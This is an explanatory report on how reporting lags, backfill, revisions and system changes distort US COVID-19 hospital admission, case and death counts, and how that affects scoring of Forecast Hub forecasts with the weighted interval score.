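# Reporting artefacts and backfill in US COVID-19 hospitalisation data and their effect on forecast evaluation

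## How COVID-19 forecasts are made and scored

Since 2020, the United States has counted hospital admissions of patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19, and research teams have tried to predict those counts a few weeks ahead. The counts contain reporting artefacts, which are features caused by how hospitals and agencies report rather than by the epidemic. One artefact, backfill, affects forecasters every week because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes each week's figure before all hospitals have reported, then revises it, usually upward, as late reports arrive. Forecasters have only the early figures to work from, but evaluators normally score the forecasts months later against the revised ones.

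In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% prediction interval from 2,500 to 5,800. That would be a slight fall from the 3,800 admissions "so far reported" for the week ending 10 October, which was an early value. Hospitals can use such forecasts to plan extra staffing, buy supplies and time elective operations, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*, an introduction for the general reader.

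### Two dates for every count

Every published count has two dates. The reference week is the Sunday-to-Saturday week in which the patients entered hospital, and the issue date is the day the agency published that value. One reference week can therefore have several values, each with its own issue date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a database, run by the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, that attaches both dates to every observation and keeps the old values when new ones arrive.

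The table below shows the idea for one state. The numbers are invented.

| Reference week | Issued 8 January | Issued 15 January | Issued 22 January |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 29 December – 4 January | 410 | 452 | 460 |
| 5 – 11 January | – | 430 | 481 |
| 12 – 18 January | – | – | 425 |

Each column is a data version, the whole dataset as it stood on one issue date (economists call this a "vintage"). Each row shows the successive values reported for one reference week. A forecaster who downloaded the data on 15 January saw admissions fall from 452 to 430. A week later, the data for the same two reference weeks showed a rise from 460 to 481 because more reports had come in.

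The reporting lag is the time between the end of a reference week and the first published value for that week, which is four days in the table. A revision is any later change to a published value. Backfill, in the strict sense, is revision caused by late reports, although Reinhart and colleagues use the word for the whole process, including corrections of errors. Final data are the version that an analyst treats as settled, usually downloaded weeks or months after the season, although an agency can still change values after that.

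### The Forecast Hub

A Forecast Hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, archives them and combines them. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with CDC in April 2020. The hub began with forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations and added weekly cases in July 2020 (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). Any team that followed the format could take part. By May 2022 the archive held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models.

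The Hub also time-stamped every submission, so anyone can verify when a forecast became public. The archive is therefore a record of prospective forecasts, which teams submitted before they could know the outcome. A retrospective forecast, computed afterwards for a past date, comes with no guarantee that it was made without knowledge of the outcome.

The list of targets shrank over time. CDC stopped publicising case forecasts in December 2021 because they had proved unreliable. According to its timeline, the original COVID-19 Forecast Hub ended case forecasts in February 2023, death forecasts in March 2023, and all submissions on 1 May 2024. CDC then took over coordination and rebuilt the project around hospital admissions, with a first deadline on 20 November 2024.

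The new Hub collects weekly hospitalisation forecasts, whereas the original collected daily ones. Teams forecast admissions for the whole country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Under CDC's current instructions to teams, *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, they submit by 11 p.m. Eastern time each Wednesday, and the main forecasts cover the current week and the next three. Since June 2025 teams may also forecast the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19.

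Teams may in addition submit an estimate for the week that has just ended. At first sight this is odd, since CDC releases a preliminary count for that week on the same Wednesday. But the count is incomplete, and an estimate of what it will finally be is still useful. Forecasters call such an estimate a nowcast. For a deadline of Wednesday 14 October 2026, the nowcast concerned the week ending 10 October and the furthest forecast the week ending 7 November. (CDC's "reference date" is the Saturday after the deadline, in this case 17 October. It labels the submission and has nothing to do with the reference week of a count.)

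Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, each of which is a number of admissions. For the quantile at level 0.9, the forecaster judges that there is a 90% chance that actual admissions will be at or below that number. The required levels are 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median. The other 22 form 11 pairs that mark the ends of central prediction intervals. For example, the quantiles at 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of the 95% interval.

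CDC combines the submissions into one forecast, the CDC ensemble, by taking the median of the teams' values for every place, week and quantile level. If three teams put the 0.9 quantile for a state at 500, 560 and 900, the ensemble value is 560, so the extreme value has little effect. The original Hub used the arithmetic mean until July 2020, when it switched to the median. In mid-October 2026 the ensemble included 13 admissions forecasts from 12 groups.

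Scoring forecasts requires an agreed set of outcomes. The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub treated Johns Hopkins University's case and death counts as "ground truth" and took hospitalisations from the federal site HealthData.gov. The present Hub uses data from the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the CDC system to which hospitals report their admissions. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* (2024), the instructions for the first season, names the NHSN dataset as the source of "truth data" for retrospective evaluation.

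Whoever scores the forecasts must also choose which version of the NHSN data to use, because values for the same week differ between versions. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored death forecasts against the Johns Hopkins data as of 16 November 2021. They left out values first published in the two weeks before that date because those might still change.

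### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The simplest check on a probabilistic forecast is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside its intervals at a given level. Well-calibrated 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models that forecast deaths, and only the ensemble came close to the expected coverage at both levels they examined. Its 50% intervals contained 53% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 90%. The 95% intervals of three other models contained only about a third of outcomes.

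A forecaster can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful to a hospital. A good score should therefore reward narrow intervals as well as penalise misses. It also has to work with quantiles, because the Hub does not store full probability distributions. This rules out the logarithmic score used in earlier influenza challenges, which requires the probability of the exact outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) proposed the weighted interval score (WIS) instead. WIS is now the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting with wastewater data.

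For a forecast with median *m* and *K* central intervals, and an outcome *y*, the score is

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+0.5}\left(0.5\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_k\right)$$

where the interval score of the *k*-th interval, with lower end *l* and upper end *u*, is

$$\mathrm{IS}_k = (u_k-l_k) + \frac{2}{\alpha_k}\times d_k$$

and *d* is the distance by which *y* falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better.

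The term |*y* − *m*| is the absolute error of the median. α is the probability that the forecaster places outside an interval, so it is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. The width *u* − *l* penalises wide intervals, whether or not they contain the outcome. The factor 2/α makes the penalty for a miss larger for intervals with higher nominal coverage. Each admission by which the outcome misses a 95% interval adds 40 points to the interval score, compared with 4 points for a 50% interval. With the Hub's 23 quantiles, *K* is 11.

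In an example from Cramer and colleagues, a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30. The width contributes 20 and the miss contributes 4 × 10 = 40, for an interval score of 60. (The paper labels the 40 a penalty for underprediction, but it is a penalty for overprediction because the forecast was too high.) If the same forecast also has a median of 50 and a 90% interval from 20 to 80, the outcome lies inside the wider interval, whose score is just its width, 60. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 20 for the median, plus 0.25 × 60 for the 50% interval, plus 0.05 × 60 for the 90% interval, which equals 28. Dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 11.2. If the outcome had been 50, the WIS would still have been 3.2 because both intervals have width.

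The weights α/2 cancel the factor 2/α, so the weighted penalty for missing an interval is the distance from the outcome to the interval's nearest end. Once the outcome lies beyond the widest interval, each further admission of error therefore adds exactly one point to the WIS. If a forecaster gives a single number and no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than what they believe.

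Unlike the logarithmic score, the WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with an expected value of 60 and a narrower one with an expected value of 80, for an outcome of 190. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gives 190 a little more probability. The higher forecast gets the better WIS because its quantiles lie closer to the outcome. Its WIS is 88.9, against 105.3 for the lower forecast, according to figures later supplied in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). For planning hospital beds, the WIS ranking seems more sensible, though Bracher and colleagues concede that the logarithmic score may suit cases in which a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

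### Comparing models

A WIS of 11.2 is hard to interpret by itself because it may be excellent for a large state in January but poor for a small one in June. Evaluators therefore compare it with the score of a baseline model, a deliberately simple forecast that any serious model should beat. The Hub's baseline uses the latest count available on the forecast date as its median for every future week, and it derives the spread around that median from past week-to-week changes. If the latest count is too low, the baseline's median will also be too low.

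Relative WIS is one model's mean WIS divided by another's, usually the baseline's. A value below 1 means the first model had the smaller error. In the mortality evaluation, the ensemble scored 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline, while ten of the 28 models, including the baseline, scored 1 or more. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series, as its baseline, so its relative WIS values are not directly comparable with those measured against a flat line.

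A plain ratio of two models' average WIS is fair only if both models forecast the same places and weeks. Teams skip some, and a team that skips the hard weeks would look better than it is. Evaluators therefore compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both submitted. They then take the geometric mean of all the ratios that involve a given model and rescale so that the baseline has a value of 1. Published relative WIS values often come from this procedure and can differ somewhat from the plain ratio.

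The WIS is in the units of the data, in this case admissions, so large states can dominate an average score. Suppose a point forecast misses by 10% in a state with 2,000 admissions and by 50% in a state with 20. The errors add 200 and 10 points, so the average of 105 almost entirely reflects the large state. Weeks near the peak of a wave outweigh quiet weeks in the same way. The mortality evaluation left national forecasts out of its averages because their scores would have dominated the results.

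Bracher and colleagues defend the emphasis on large numbers, arguing that a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a heavier penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. This is reasonable for planning for the greatest burden, but less so for judging which model works best in a typical state. One alternative is to take logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring, which turns the WIS into a measure of relative error. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* reports a test of this on forecasts from the European counterpart of the Hub. After the transformation, a country's overall incidence had much less influence on the scores, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably.

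## How hospital admissions reach the public dataset

A state's weekly total is the sum of many hospitals' reports, any of which can be late, missing or wrong. Some faults disappear from later versions of the data because hospitals send the missing reports or CDC corrects a mistake. Others are never fixed, so even the final data differ somewhat from the true number of admissions.

Following one patient helps show where the faults arise. Suppose a 70-year-old with COVID-19 is admitted to hospital on Saturday 7 December 2024, the last day of the reference week that began on 1 December.

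### From a positive test to the hospital's count

A patient counts as a COVID-19 admission only with laboratory confirmation. CDC's protocol for hospitals, *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024), accepts a positive PCR or antigen test up to 14 days old. The definition does not mention the reason for admission, so a patient with a broken hip and a recent positive test would seem to count as well. Earlier in the pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, told hospitals in its *Webinar Q and A* (2021) to count patients they were treating for an active infection, with no fixed limit on the age of the test. The long series therefore mixes slightly different definitions.

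A hospital counts each new admission once, on the day of admission, if a positive test result is available that day. If the result comes later, CDC does not require the hospital to go back and add the patient. A patient who arrives on Saturday evening and whose test comes back positive on Sunday may therefore never enter the data. If the hospital does add the patient, the admission may first appear as an upward revision.

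Hospitals can also overcount admissions because they report both new admissions and the number of patients currently in beds, which are easy to confuse. CDC's *COVID-19 Guidance for Hospital Reporting and FAQs* (2023) gives the example of a hospital with 12 current COVID-19 patients, three of whom arrived the day before. If the hospital entered 12 as its new admissions, it would quadruple that day's figure. If it made the same mistake every day, a patient who stayed for a week would count seven times. A patient who goes home and returns with an active infection correctly counts twice, because the dataset measures admissions rather than people.

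### From the hospital to CDC

Hospitals submit daily numbers or one weekly total through a web form, an uploaded file or a direct link between computer systems. The weekly form opens only after the week has ended, according to CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data New Resources and FAQs* (2024), so hospitals that use it have from Sunday to Tuesday to submit. For the week of 1–7 December, the deadline was Tuesday 10 December at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time, the night before CDC's first release. When the Tuesday is a federal holiday, the deadline moves to Wednesday, the day of the release.

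Some hospitals submit data to CDC through a state health department, hospital chain or software vendor. In April 2021, 32 states were certified to submit on behalf of hospitals, according to *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In autumn 2025, a Georgia state official told News From The States that some hospitals there report cases to the state and others report directly to CDC. An intermediary saves hospitals work, but a fault in its system can delay data from many hospitals at once.

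Some hospitals have had to send the same numbers to both their state and the federal government. HHS told hospitals that receiving both a state's submission and an automatic one would cause no issues, which suggests that the federal system did not add the two together. Double counting is more likely when it is unclear which hospital a report covers. Several hospitals can share one Medicare certification number, so CDC asks for a separate report from each. If a chain entered its combined total under one hospital and also reported the others separately, it would count some admissions twice.

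Hospitals that report late probably differ systematically from those that report on time. Hospital associations told GAO that small and rural hospitals had fewer staff for reporting, especially at weekends. Reporting is also a heavier burden for hospitals without automated tools, according to Infection Control Today (2025). The hospitals missing from an early version of the data may therefore be smaller and more rural than average.

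The rules have also allowed some gaps and errors to remain in the data. Under CDC's 2023 guidance, a hospital hit by a hurricane or a cyberattack could suspend reporting and did not have to fill in the missing days afterwards. In December 2020, HHS told hospitals that correcting errors more than a week old was optional.

Hospitals that do not report face a severe penalty, but only after a long process. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two large public insurance programmes, can exclude a hospital from both. CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) describes a review every four weeks and four warning letters in turn, with a further 30 days to comply after the last. A hospital could therefore fail to report for about 20 weeks, most of a winter season, before it risked exclusion. The process stops once the hospital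 complies, so an occasional late report carries little risk.

### Federal checks and the state total

NHSN checks each file on arrival. Under the September 2024 specification, the count of new admissions in each age group had to be a whole number from 0 to 100. The system rejected blanks, and CDC warned hospitals that even an extra space in a column name could cause problems. A hospital whose upload fails on Tuesday night may miss the Wednesday release. The checks do not catch plausible errors, such as entering 12 instead of 3, or zero when the number is unknown.

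HHS officials told GAO that they also checked submitted data for negative values, inconsistencies and anomalies. They described a case in which HHS corrected its data after members of the public noticed that federal figures on bed use for one state differed greatly from those on the state's own dashboard.

Corrections can take time. Under CDC's 2023 guidance, federal staff raised problems with state officials and did not normally contact hospitals without the state's permission. Corrections can raise or lower the published figures, even when no reports were late.

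CDC then adds up the reports for each state. A hospital that has not reported contributes nothing to the total. Suppose a state has 50 hospitals, each with eight admissions a week. If 39 of them report, the total is 312. If all 50 report the following week, the total is 400, an apparent rise of 28% although admissions have not changed. The public files also give the number of reporting hospitals, which can help users tell whether a jump comes from a change in reporting. Forecasters can divide the total by the share of hospitals that reported, but this correction is approximate because hospitals differ in size.

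### The Wednesday and Friday releases

CDC publishes each week's state totals twice. A preliminary version of its *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics By Jurisdiction, National Healthcare Safety Network* appears every Wednesday, with data for the week that ended the previous Saturday. The main version follows on Friday or Saturday and includes reports that arrived in the meantime. The first value for the week of 1–7 December 2024 was due on Wednesday 11 December, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the Delphi forecasting group's documentation for its copy of the data. The fuller value was due two or three days later.

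The Forecast Hub's deadline is Wednesday evening, so teams have only the preliminary value for the latest week. Code in one of Delphi's forecasting reports, for example, downloads the preliminary file on Wednesdays and Thursdays and the main file on all other days.

Delphi calls the Friday values "finalized", but CDC continues to revise them, mostly within the next two months. Delphi's list of variables describes the numbers as "total hospitalized patients", although the underlying CDC field contains new admissions. A hospital that confuses the two in its own report can overstate its admissions.

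A separate CDC file gives each state's admission rate and a level from "very low" to "very high". CDC does not revise or backfill these values after publication, so the rate for a given state and week can differ from the one in the main file, even though both files use reports to NHSN.

### Changes of system and mandate

Hospitals have reported in this way only since November 2024. The table lists the main reporting periods since July 2020, with dates taken from GAO's report, CDC's 2023 guidance, CMS's 2024 memorandum and CDC's notes to the main weekly file.

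| Period | Where hospitals reported | What they submitted | Federal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2020 – 14 December 2022 | HHS, often through a contractor or state | Daily reports | From 2 September 2020 |
| 15 December 2022 – 10 June 2023 | NHSN | Daily reports | Yes |
| 11 June 2023 – 30 April 2024 | NHSN | Weekly reports with a number for each day | Yes |
| 1 May – 31 October 2024 | NHSN | Voluntary reports | No |
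| Since 1 November 2024 | NHSN | Weekly reports with daily numbers or a weekly total | Yes |

The federal government first asked hospitals for COVID-19 data through NHSN on 29 March 2020. In April, HHS launched its own system, HHS Protect, to which hospitals could report through the contractor TeleTracking. In a memo dated 10 July, HHS told hospitals to stop sending these data to CDC, and it removed the NHSN option on 15 July. HHS officials told GAO that they made the change because the NHSN data were incomplete and CDC could not quickly add questions about remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug that HHS was allocating among states. The White House task force had wanted the new questions within four days.

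NPR (2020) reported that hospitals had only a few days' notice of the change. According to ProPublica, it was unclear for a time how many COVID-19 patients were in hospital nationwide. On 31 July, 34 current and former members of a federal advisory committee on infection control warned of "serious consequences on data integrity" (quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *CDC COVID-19 Database Retired*).

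More than 80% of hospitals were reporting by November 2020, after CMS had made reporting a condition of Medicare and Medicaid payment. By 2 June 2021, at least 95% of hospitals were reporting some data in every state except Alaska and Colorado. HHS officials told GAO that coverage rose after the CMS requirement, so the requirement may have contributed more to the increase than the new system did. Part of the recorded rise in admissions in autumn 2020 may come from hospitals that had just begun to report.

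The current weekly file starts in August 2020, after the July switch. However, the routine quality review covers only dates from 1 December 2020 onwards, and Delphi warns that earlier values may be anomalous or invalid.

In the older daily reports, hospitals entered the previous day's admissions, so the figure dated Sunday was the number of people admitted on Saturday. Delphi's *Department of Health & Human Services*, which documents the older series, explains that the group moves every value back by one day. The group then adds adult and child admissions together, and the original Forecast Hub used this sum as the outcome for its hospitalisation forecasts.

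An analyst who added up the values dated Sunday to Saturday without moving the dates back a day would get the admissions from the previous Saturday to Friday. If admissions were rising steadily by 20% a week, this total would be about 2.6% too low. During a decline, it would be too high.

**Return to NHSN and weekly reporting.** Hospitals went back to reporting through NHSN on 15 December 2022. HHS made no substantive changes to the questions, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Reminder* (2022). But each hospital now needed an NHSN identification number, which CDC also intended to use to join old and new records. A wrong match could drop a hospital from the long series or list it under two numbers.

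On 11 June 2023, a month after the federal public health emergency ended, CDC switched hospitals from daily to weekly submission, but they still reported a separate number for each day. The deadline for the first week, 11 to 17 June, was Tuesday 20 June, so Sunday's admissions could take up to nine days to reach the federal government and Saturday's up to three.

The requirement for hospitals to report admissions expired on 30 April 2024, making reporting voluntary from 1 May. Delphi puts coverage in May 2024 at 78% of emergency departments, though it presumably means hospitals. It warns that the counts from this period may not be fully representative.

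Underreporting was much worse for RSV, another respiratory virus. So few hospitals reported RSV admissions that the total may be too low by a factor of about 100. Backfill does not reliably fill such gaps, because hospitals that chose not to report had no duty to send the missing numbers later.

The system changed again just before the winter. CDC introduced new forms on 9 October, while reporting was still voluntary, and warned that figures might fluctuate from 18 October. Reporting became mandatory again on 1 November. CDC then stopped updating an older file, now archived as CDC's *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2026).

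These changes affected the first season of CDC's new Forecast Hub. By the first deadline, on 20 November 2024, the new mandate had covered only two complete reference weeks. A model fitted to the preceding months could forecast epidemic growth because hospitals had resumed reporting.

### Excluded hospitals and the mismatch between two series

The public total would omit some admissions even if every hospital followed the reporting rules. CMS requires weekly reports from general, long-term care, children's, cancer, critical access (small rural) and Indian Health Service hospitals. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals report once a year, in January, for the previous week only. The weekly series excludes these hospitals and religious non-medical facilities.

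According to Delphi, the older HHS series also excluded Indian Health Service, Department of Veterans Affairs and military hospitals. Delphi does not list these exclusions for the newer NHSN series, and CDC's 2023 guidance included all three groups among the hospitals that should report every week. However, they may not all report now, because the 2024 mandate applies to hospitals that participate in Medicare and Medicaid.

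Delphi compared the two series, which overlap for most of the period from August 2020 to April 2024, and found them largely equivalent for COVID-19 and influenza. However, the HHS values were substantially lower than the NHSN values in Louisiana, Nevada, Tennessee, Georgia (until 2023) and Puerto Rico (in late 2020 and early 2021). One series also occasionally shows a spike in a single place that the other lacks.

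Delphi does not explain the differences. The hospitals missing from the HHS series may account for part of them, but veterans' hospitals exist throughout the country, so their absence cannot easily explain why five places stand out. Georgia and Puerto Rico differed only for a time, which suggests a reporting or processing problem that was later fixed.

Because of this mismatch, a forecaster who trained a model on HHS values for Louisiana up to April 2024 and NHSN values thereafter could introduce an artificial jump in admissions where the two series meet. The NHSN file goes back to August 2020, so the forecaster can avoid this by using it throughout. However, the changes in coverage during 2020 and 2024 affect the NHSN file too.

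### The autumn 2025 shutdown

The federal shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 interrupted CDC's usual releases of respiratory data, as WTOP's *CDC data blackout during shutdown raising flu season concerns* (2025) reported. On 31 October, PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) listed hospitalisations among the paused data and gave 26 September as the last update. The NHSN series charted in The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, October 7* (2025) ends on 20 September, which is consistent with that update because the Friday release of 26 September would have covered the week ending 20 September.

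CDC's data returned gradually. The agency updated its weekly influenza report in mid-November, but its wastewater data were still out of date on 18 November, according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025). National data on RSV hospitalisations were also still delayed that month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RSV admissions low, but rising*. The exact date the NHSN admissions files resumed is uncertain.

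If hospitals continued to submit data during the shutdown, CDC could add the missing weeks afterwards, so an interruption in publication does not necessarily leave a gap in the final data. A dataset downloaded later may therefore contain values for October 2025 that no forecaster could see at the time.

CDC's forecast page for October 2026 shows that it was publishing NHSN counts again by that month. CDC also describes its state admission levels as weekly and based on NHSN. There could still have been shorter interruptions or smaller rule changes earlier in 2026.

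### How NHSN differs from COVID-NET

CDC has a second source of COVID-19 hospitalisation data, which users sometimes confuse with NHSN. CDC's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Hospitalization Surveillance Network (COVID-NET)* (2024) describes a network that monitors laboratory-confirmed hospitalisations at selected sites. NHSN is closer to a census because CMS requires nearly all types of hospital in every state to report. COVID-NET leaves out most hospitals by design, but a hospital that fails to report to NHSN leaves a gap in its state's total.

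COVID-NET gives hospitalisation rates by age, sex, race and ethnicity, along with patients' underlying conditions, reasons for admission and outcomes. The NHSN admissions reports divide patients only by age group, but they provide a count for every state, which the Forecast Hub needs.

COVID-NET also receives some reports late, and CDC uses a nowcast to estimate its rates for the most recent three weeks. The nowcast does not correct the NHSN counts that Hub teams forecast. COVID-NET also could not replace NHSN during the 2025 shutdown, since the same chart in The Sick Times shows no data after 20 September from the wider CDC network that includes it.

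## Irregularities in case and death reports

CDC's admissions data come from hospitals that answer the same questions under the same federal rules. The original Forecast Hub's case and death data, however, came from a dataset that the Center for Systems Science and Engineering at Johns Hopkins University (JHU CSSE) assembled mainly from state and county health departments, each with its own definitions and timetable. According to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, the JHU team had over 3,500 places around the world to cover by July 2020 and still had to check sources and collection methods by hand.

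CDC adds a late admission report to the week the patient entered hospital, whereas JHU CSSE, with some exceptions, counted cases and deaths by the date they were first reported. If someone died in November and the state reported the death in February, the February count was too high and the November count too low. Both errors remained in the final data unless someone later moved the death to November.

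### Weekly counts by subtraction

Johns Hopkins recorded cumulative totals, such as all deaths in a state since the start of the pandemic. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the Hub calculated each week's count by subtracting one Saturday's total from the next Saturday's.

The table applies this to an invented state with 5,000 deaths at the start. Exactly 100 people die each week, and the health department reports all of them promptly. In week 2 it also reports 300 deaths from the previous autumn, and in week 4 it removes 150 deaths that it had counted twice.

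| Week | Deaths that week | Late batch or correction | Cumulative total on Saturday | Weekly count by subtraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | – | 5,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | +300 | 5,500 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | – | 5,600 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −150 | 5,550 | −50 |

In the weekly counts, deaths appear to quadruple, fall back and then become negative, although nothing changed in the epidemic. Each correction made the cumulative total more accurate but distorted the weekly series. After week 2, the Hub's baseline model, which carries the last value forward, would have predicted 400 deaths per week. After week 4, it would have predicted zero, because the Hub replaced negative forecast values with zero.

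Delphi's documentation for its copy of the series, *JHU Cases and Deaths*, tells users to interpret such spikes purely as artefacts of reporting and correction. Delphi also published seven-day averages, but averaging only spreads a late batch of reports over a week. If a state adds 2,100 old deaths in one day, the average is 300 too high for seven days.

### What caused the spikes and gaps

The most regular artefact was the weekly cycle. Some counties reported few or no new cases at weekends and then high numbers on Monday or Tuesday, according to *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard*. In *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020) found that recorded deaths in their data for March to June 2020 were lowest on Sundays and Mondays. This cycle matters for daily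 forecasts but largely disappears from weekly counts, because each count covers all seven days.

Holidays could disrupt reporting more. On Thanksgiving, 26 November 2020, 20 states and territories published no update and another 10 published only part of their data, according to the COVID Tracking Project (2020), a volunteer effort to collect the states' figures. Some planned to report two days of data that Friday. Ohio skipped its updates on Christmas Day and New Year's Day that winter and included two days of data in the next day's update each time, according to *Ohio Overview*.

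Those gaps need not affect weekly counts, even though they look serious in a daily chart. Thanksgiving fell on a Thursday and the other two holidays on Fridays, so a state that caught up the next day did so within the same Sunday-to-Saturday week. The weekly count is wrong only if the catch-up runs past Saturday. This evidently happened at times, because Cramer and colleagues found large, uncorrected dips and peaks around holidays. A storm that closes laboratories or offices for several days can also leave too few cases in one week's count and too many in the next.

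A health department that falls behind may release weeks of old reports at once. On 8 December 2020, Ohio's case data included a backlog of roughly 13,000 antigen tests dating back to 1 November. The state had already warned that thousands of reports were awaiting review because of "unprecedented volume".

Ohio then found a much larger error in its death data, announcing in February 2021 that it had overlooked about 4,000 deaths, some from as early as October. Staff discovered the error during routine training, according to the Ohio Academy of Family Physicians. The state added the first 650 or so deaths on 11 February, which made up about 17% of the COVID-19 deaths announced nationwide that day. It added about 2,500 more the next day, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Ohio begins adding 4k deaths to COVID-19 totals following data collection error* (2021). Both batches fell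 in the reference week of 7–13 February, so more than 3,000 old deaths entered a single weekly count.

Teams submitting forecasts on Monday 15 February had only the version of the data with the spike. Ray and colleagues show two of their forecasts for Ohio, which were so far apart that the charts needed different scales. They list poor handling of data anomalies, software errors and wrong assumptions among the reasons teams sometimes submitted extreme forecasts. In the mortality evaluation, however, the baseline tended to have large errors when a state had just reported a big backlog, but the other models generally did not. Cramer and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams' methods, possibly including adjustments to recent data, were robust to such anomalies.

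A probable case or death meets criteria for symptoms and exposure but lacks the laboratory test needed to confirm it. On 5 April 2020, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, an association of public health officials, advised states to count both probable and confirmed cases and deaths. CDC's national figures included both from 14 April, but states adopted the change at different times.

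New Jersey added probable deaths to its total on 25 June 2020. Four days later, 1,763 of its 14,901 deaths, or 12%, were probable, according to the COVID Tracking Project's *Published data* (2020). Most of these deaths had presumably occurred in the spring wave, but in a series by date of report they all appear in late June. Colorado, Mississippi and Delaware also reported probable cases or deaths retrospectively that spring and summer.

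Compilers can also cause abrupt changes in a dataset. In the county series compiled by The New York Times, New York City's deaths rise sharply on 6 April 2020 because the newspaper switched from the city's figures to the state's. Six days later, the newspaper stopped counting cases that Georgia had labelled as non-residents, and its case count for Georgia fell for a day. Both changes appear in the notes to Social Explorer's *Coronavirus Case Data*.

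Ohio changed its source for death counts on 2 March 2021, three weeks after the backlog. Staff had been matching death records by hand to publish sooner, but the state decided that this was too prone to error and switched to death certificates that had passed through the federal system (WOSU Public Media, 2021). Its published total fell from 17,346 to 17,189 that day, so subtracting the previous total gives a daily count of −157 deaths. Deaths added later that week included 428 Ohio residents who had died outside the state.

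A state can also switch from counting deaths by date of report to counting them by date of death. This puts each death in the right week, but death certificates take time to arrive, so the most recent weeks are incomplete and the series seems to end in a decline. Forecasters then have to deal with backfill, as they do for hospital admissions. Joining the old series to the new one can also create an artificial step where they meet.

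**Duplicates.** When a health department finds that it has counted some people twice, it lowers the cumulative total, as in week 4 of the table. Teams that compile data from health departments also double-count. On 15 December 2020, according to its change log, the JHU CSSE team altered the figures for probable cases in Hays County, Texas, and then removed a double count there (JHU CSSE, 2020). The first change may have caused the double count.

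States gradually stopped publishing every day. Ohio, for example, updated its death figures only twice a week from 2 March 2021. In the TIME article *Why a Popular COVID-19 Dashboard is Struggling to Get Data*, Barone (2021) reported that by September 2021 COVID-19 data were becoming harder to find or had disappeared altogether. JHU CSSE warned that irregular updates would cause "cyclical spikes" and advised modellers to smooth the data.

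Smoothing over seven days works if a state reports at least once a week. If it reports only on Wednesdays, however, the difference between two Saturday totals covers the seven days up to Wednesday, so the series runs about three days behind. If the state misses one Wednesday, that week's count is zero and the next is twice as high as it should be.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, estimate how common obvious anomalies were in case data. They flagged a day if at least two of three statistical methods found its reported number far from what the surrounding three weeks would suggest. Of 27,489 combinations of place and week, 686 (about 2.5%) contained at least one flagged day. The true share of distorted weeks must be higher, since the test can find a sudden spike but not a slow loss of reports. It would probably catch a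 backlog on the day of its release but miss the preceding months in which the counts were too low.

### How Johns Hopkins moved late reports back

JHU CSSE tried to repair the largest spikes by "back-distribution", which means moving a late batch from its release date to earlier dates. In the invented example, the 300 late deaths would move to the previous autumn, and the count for week 2 would fall from 400 to 100. Such a revision lowers a recent value and raises older ones, whereas late reports in the admissions data usually raise the most recent values.

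The repair needed information from the health department. In Massachusetts, JHU CSSE spread the probable cases reported on 12 June 2020 over 15 April to 11 June, in line with revised state records, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. In mid-December 2020, JHU CSSE moved probable cases in Texas back as far as 1 November and redistributed cases and deaths in two New York counties, Orange and Rockland. Texas data downloaded a few days earlier therefore differed from the revised data for the previous six weeks.

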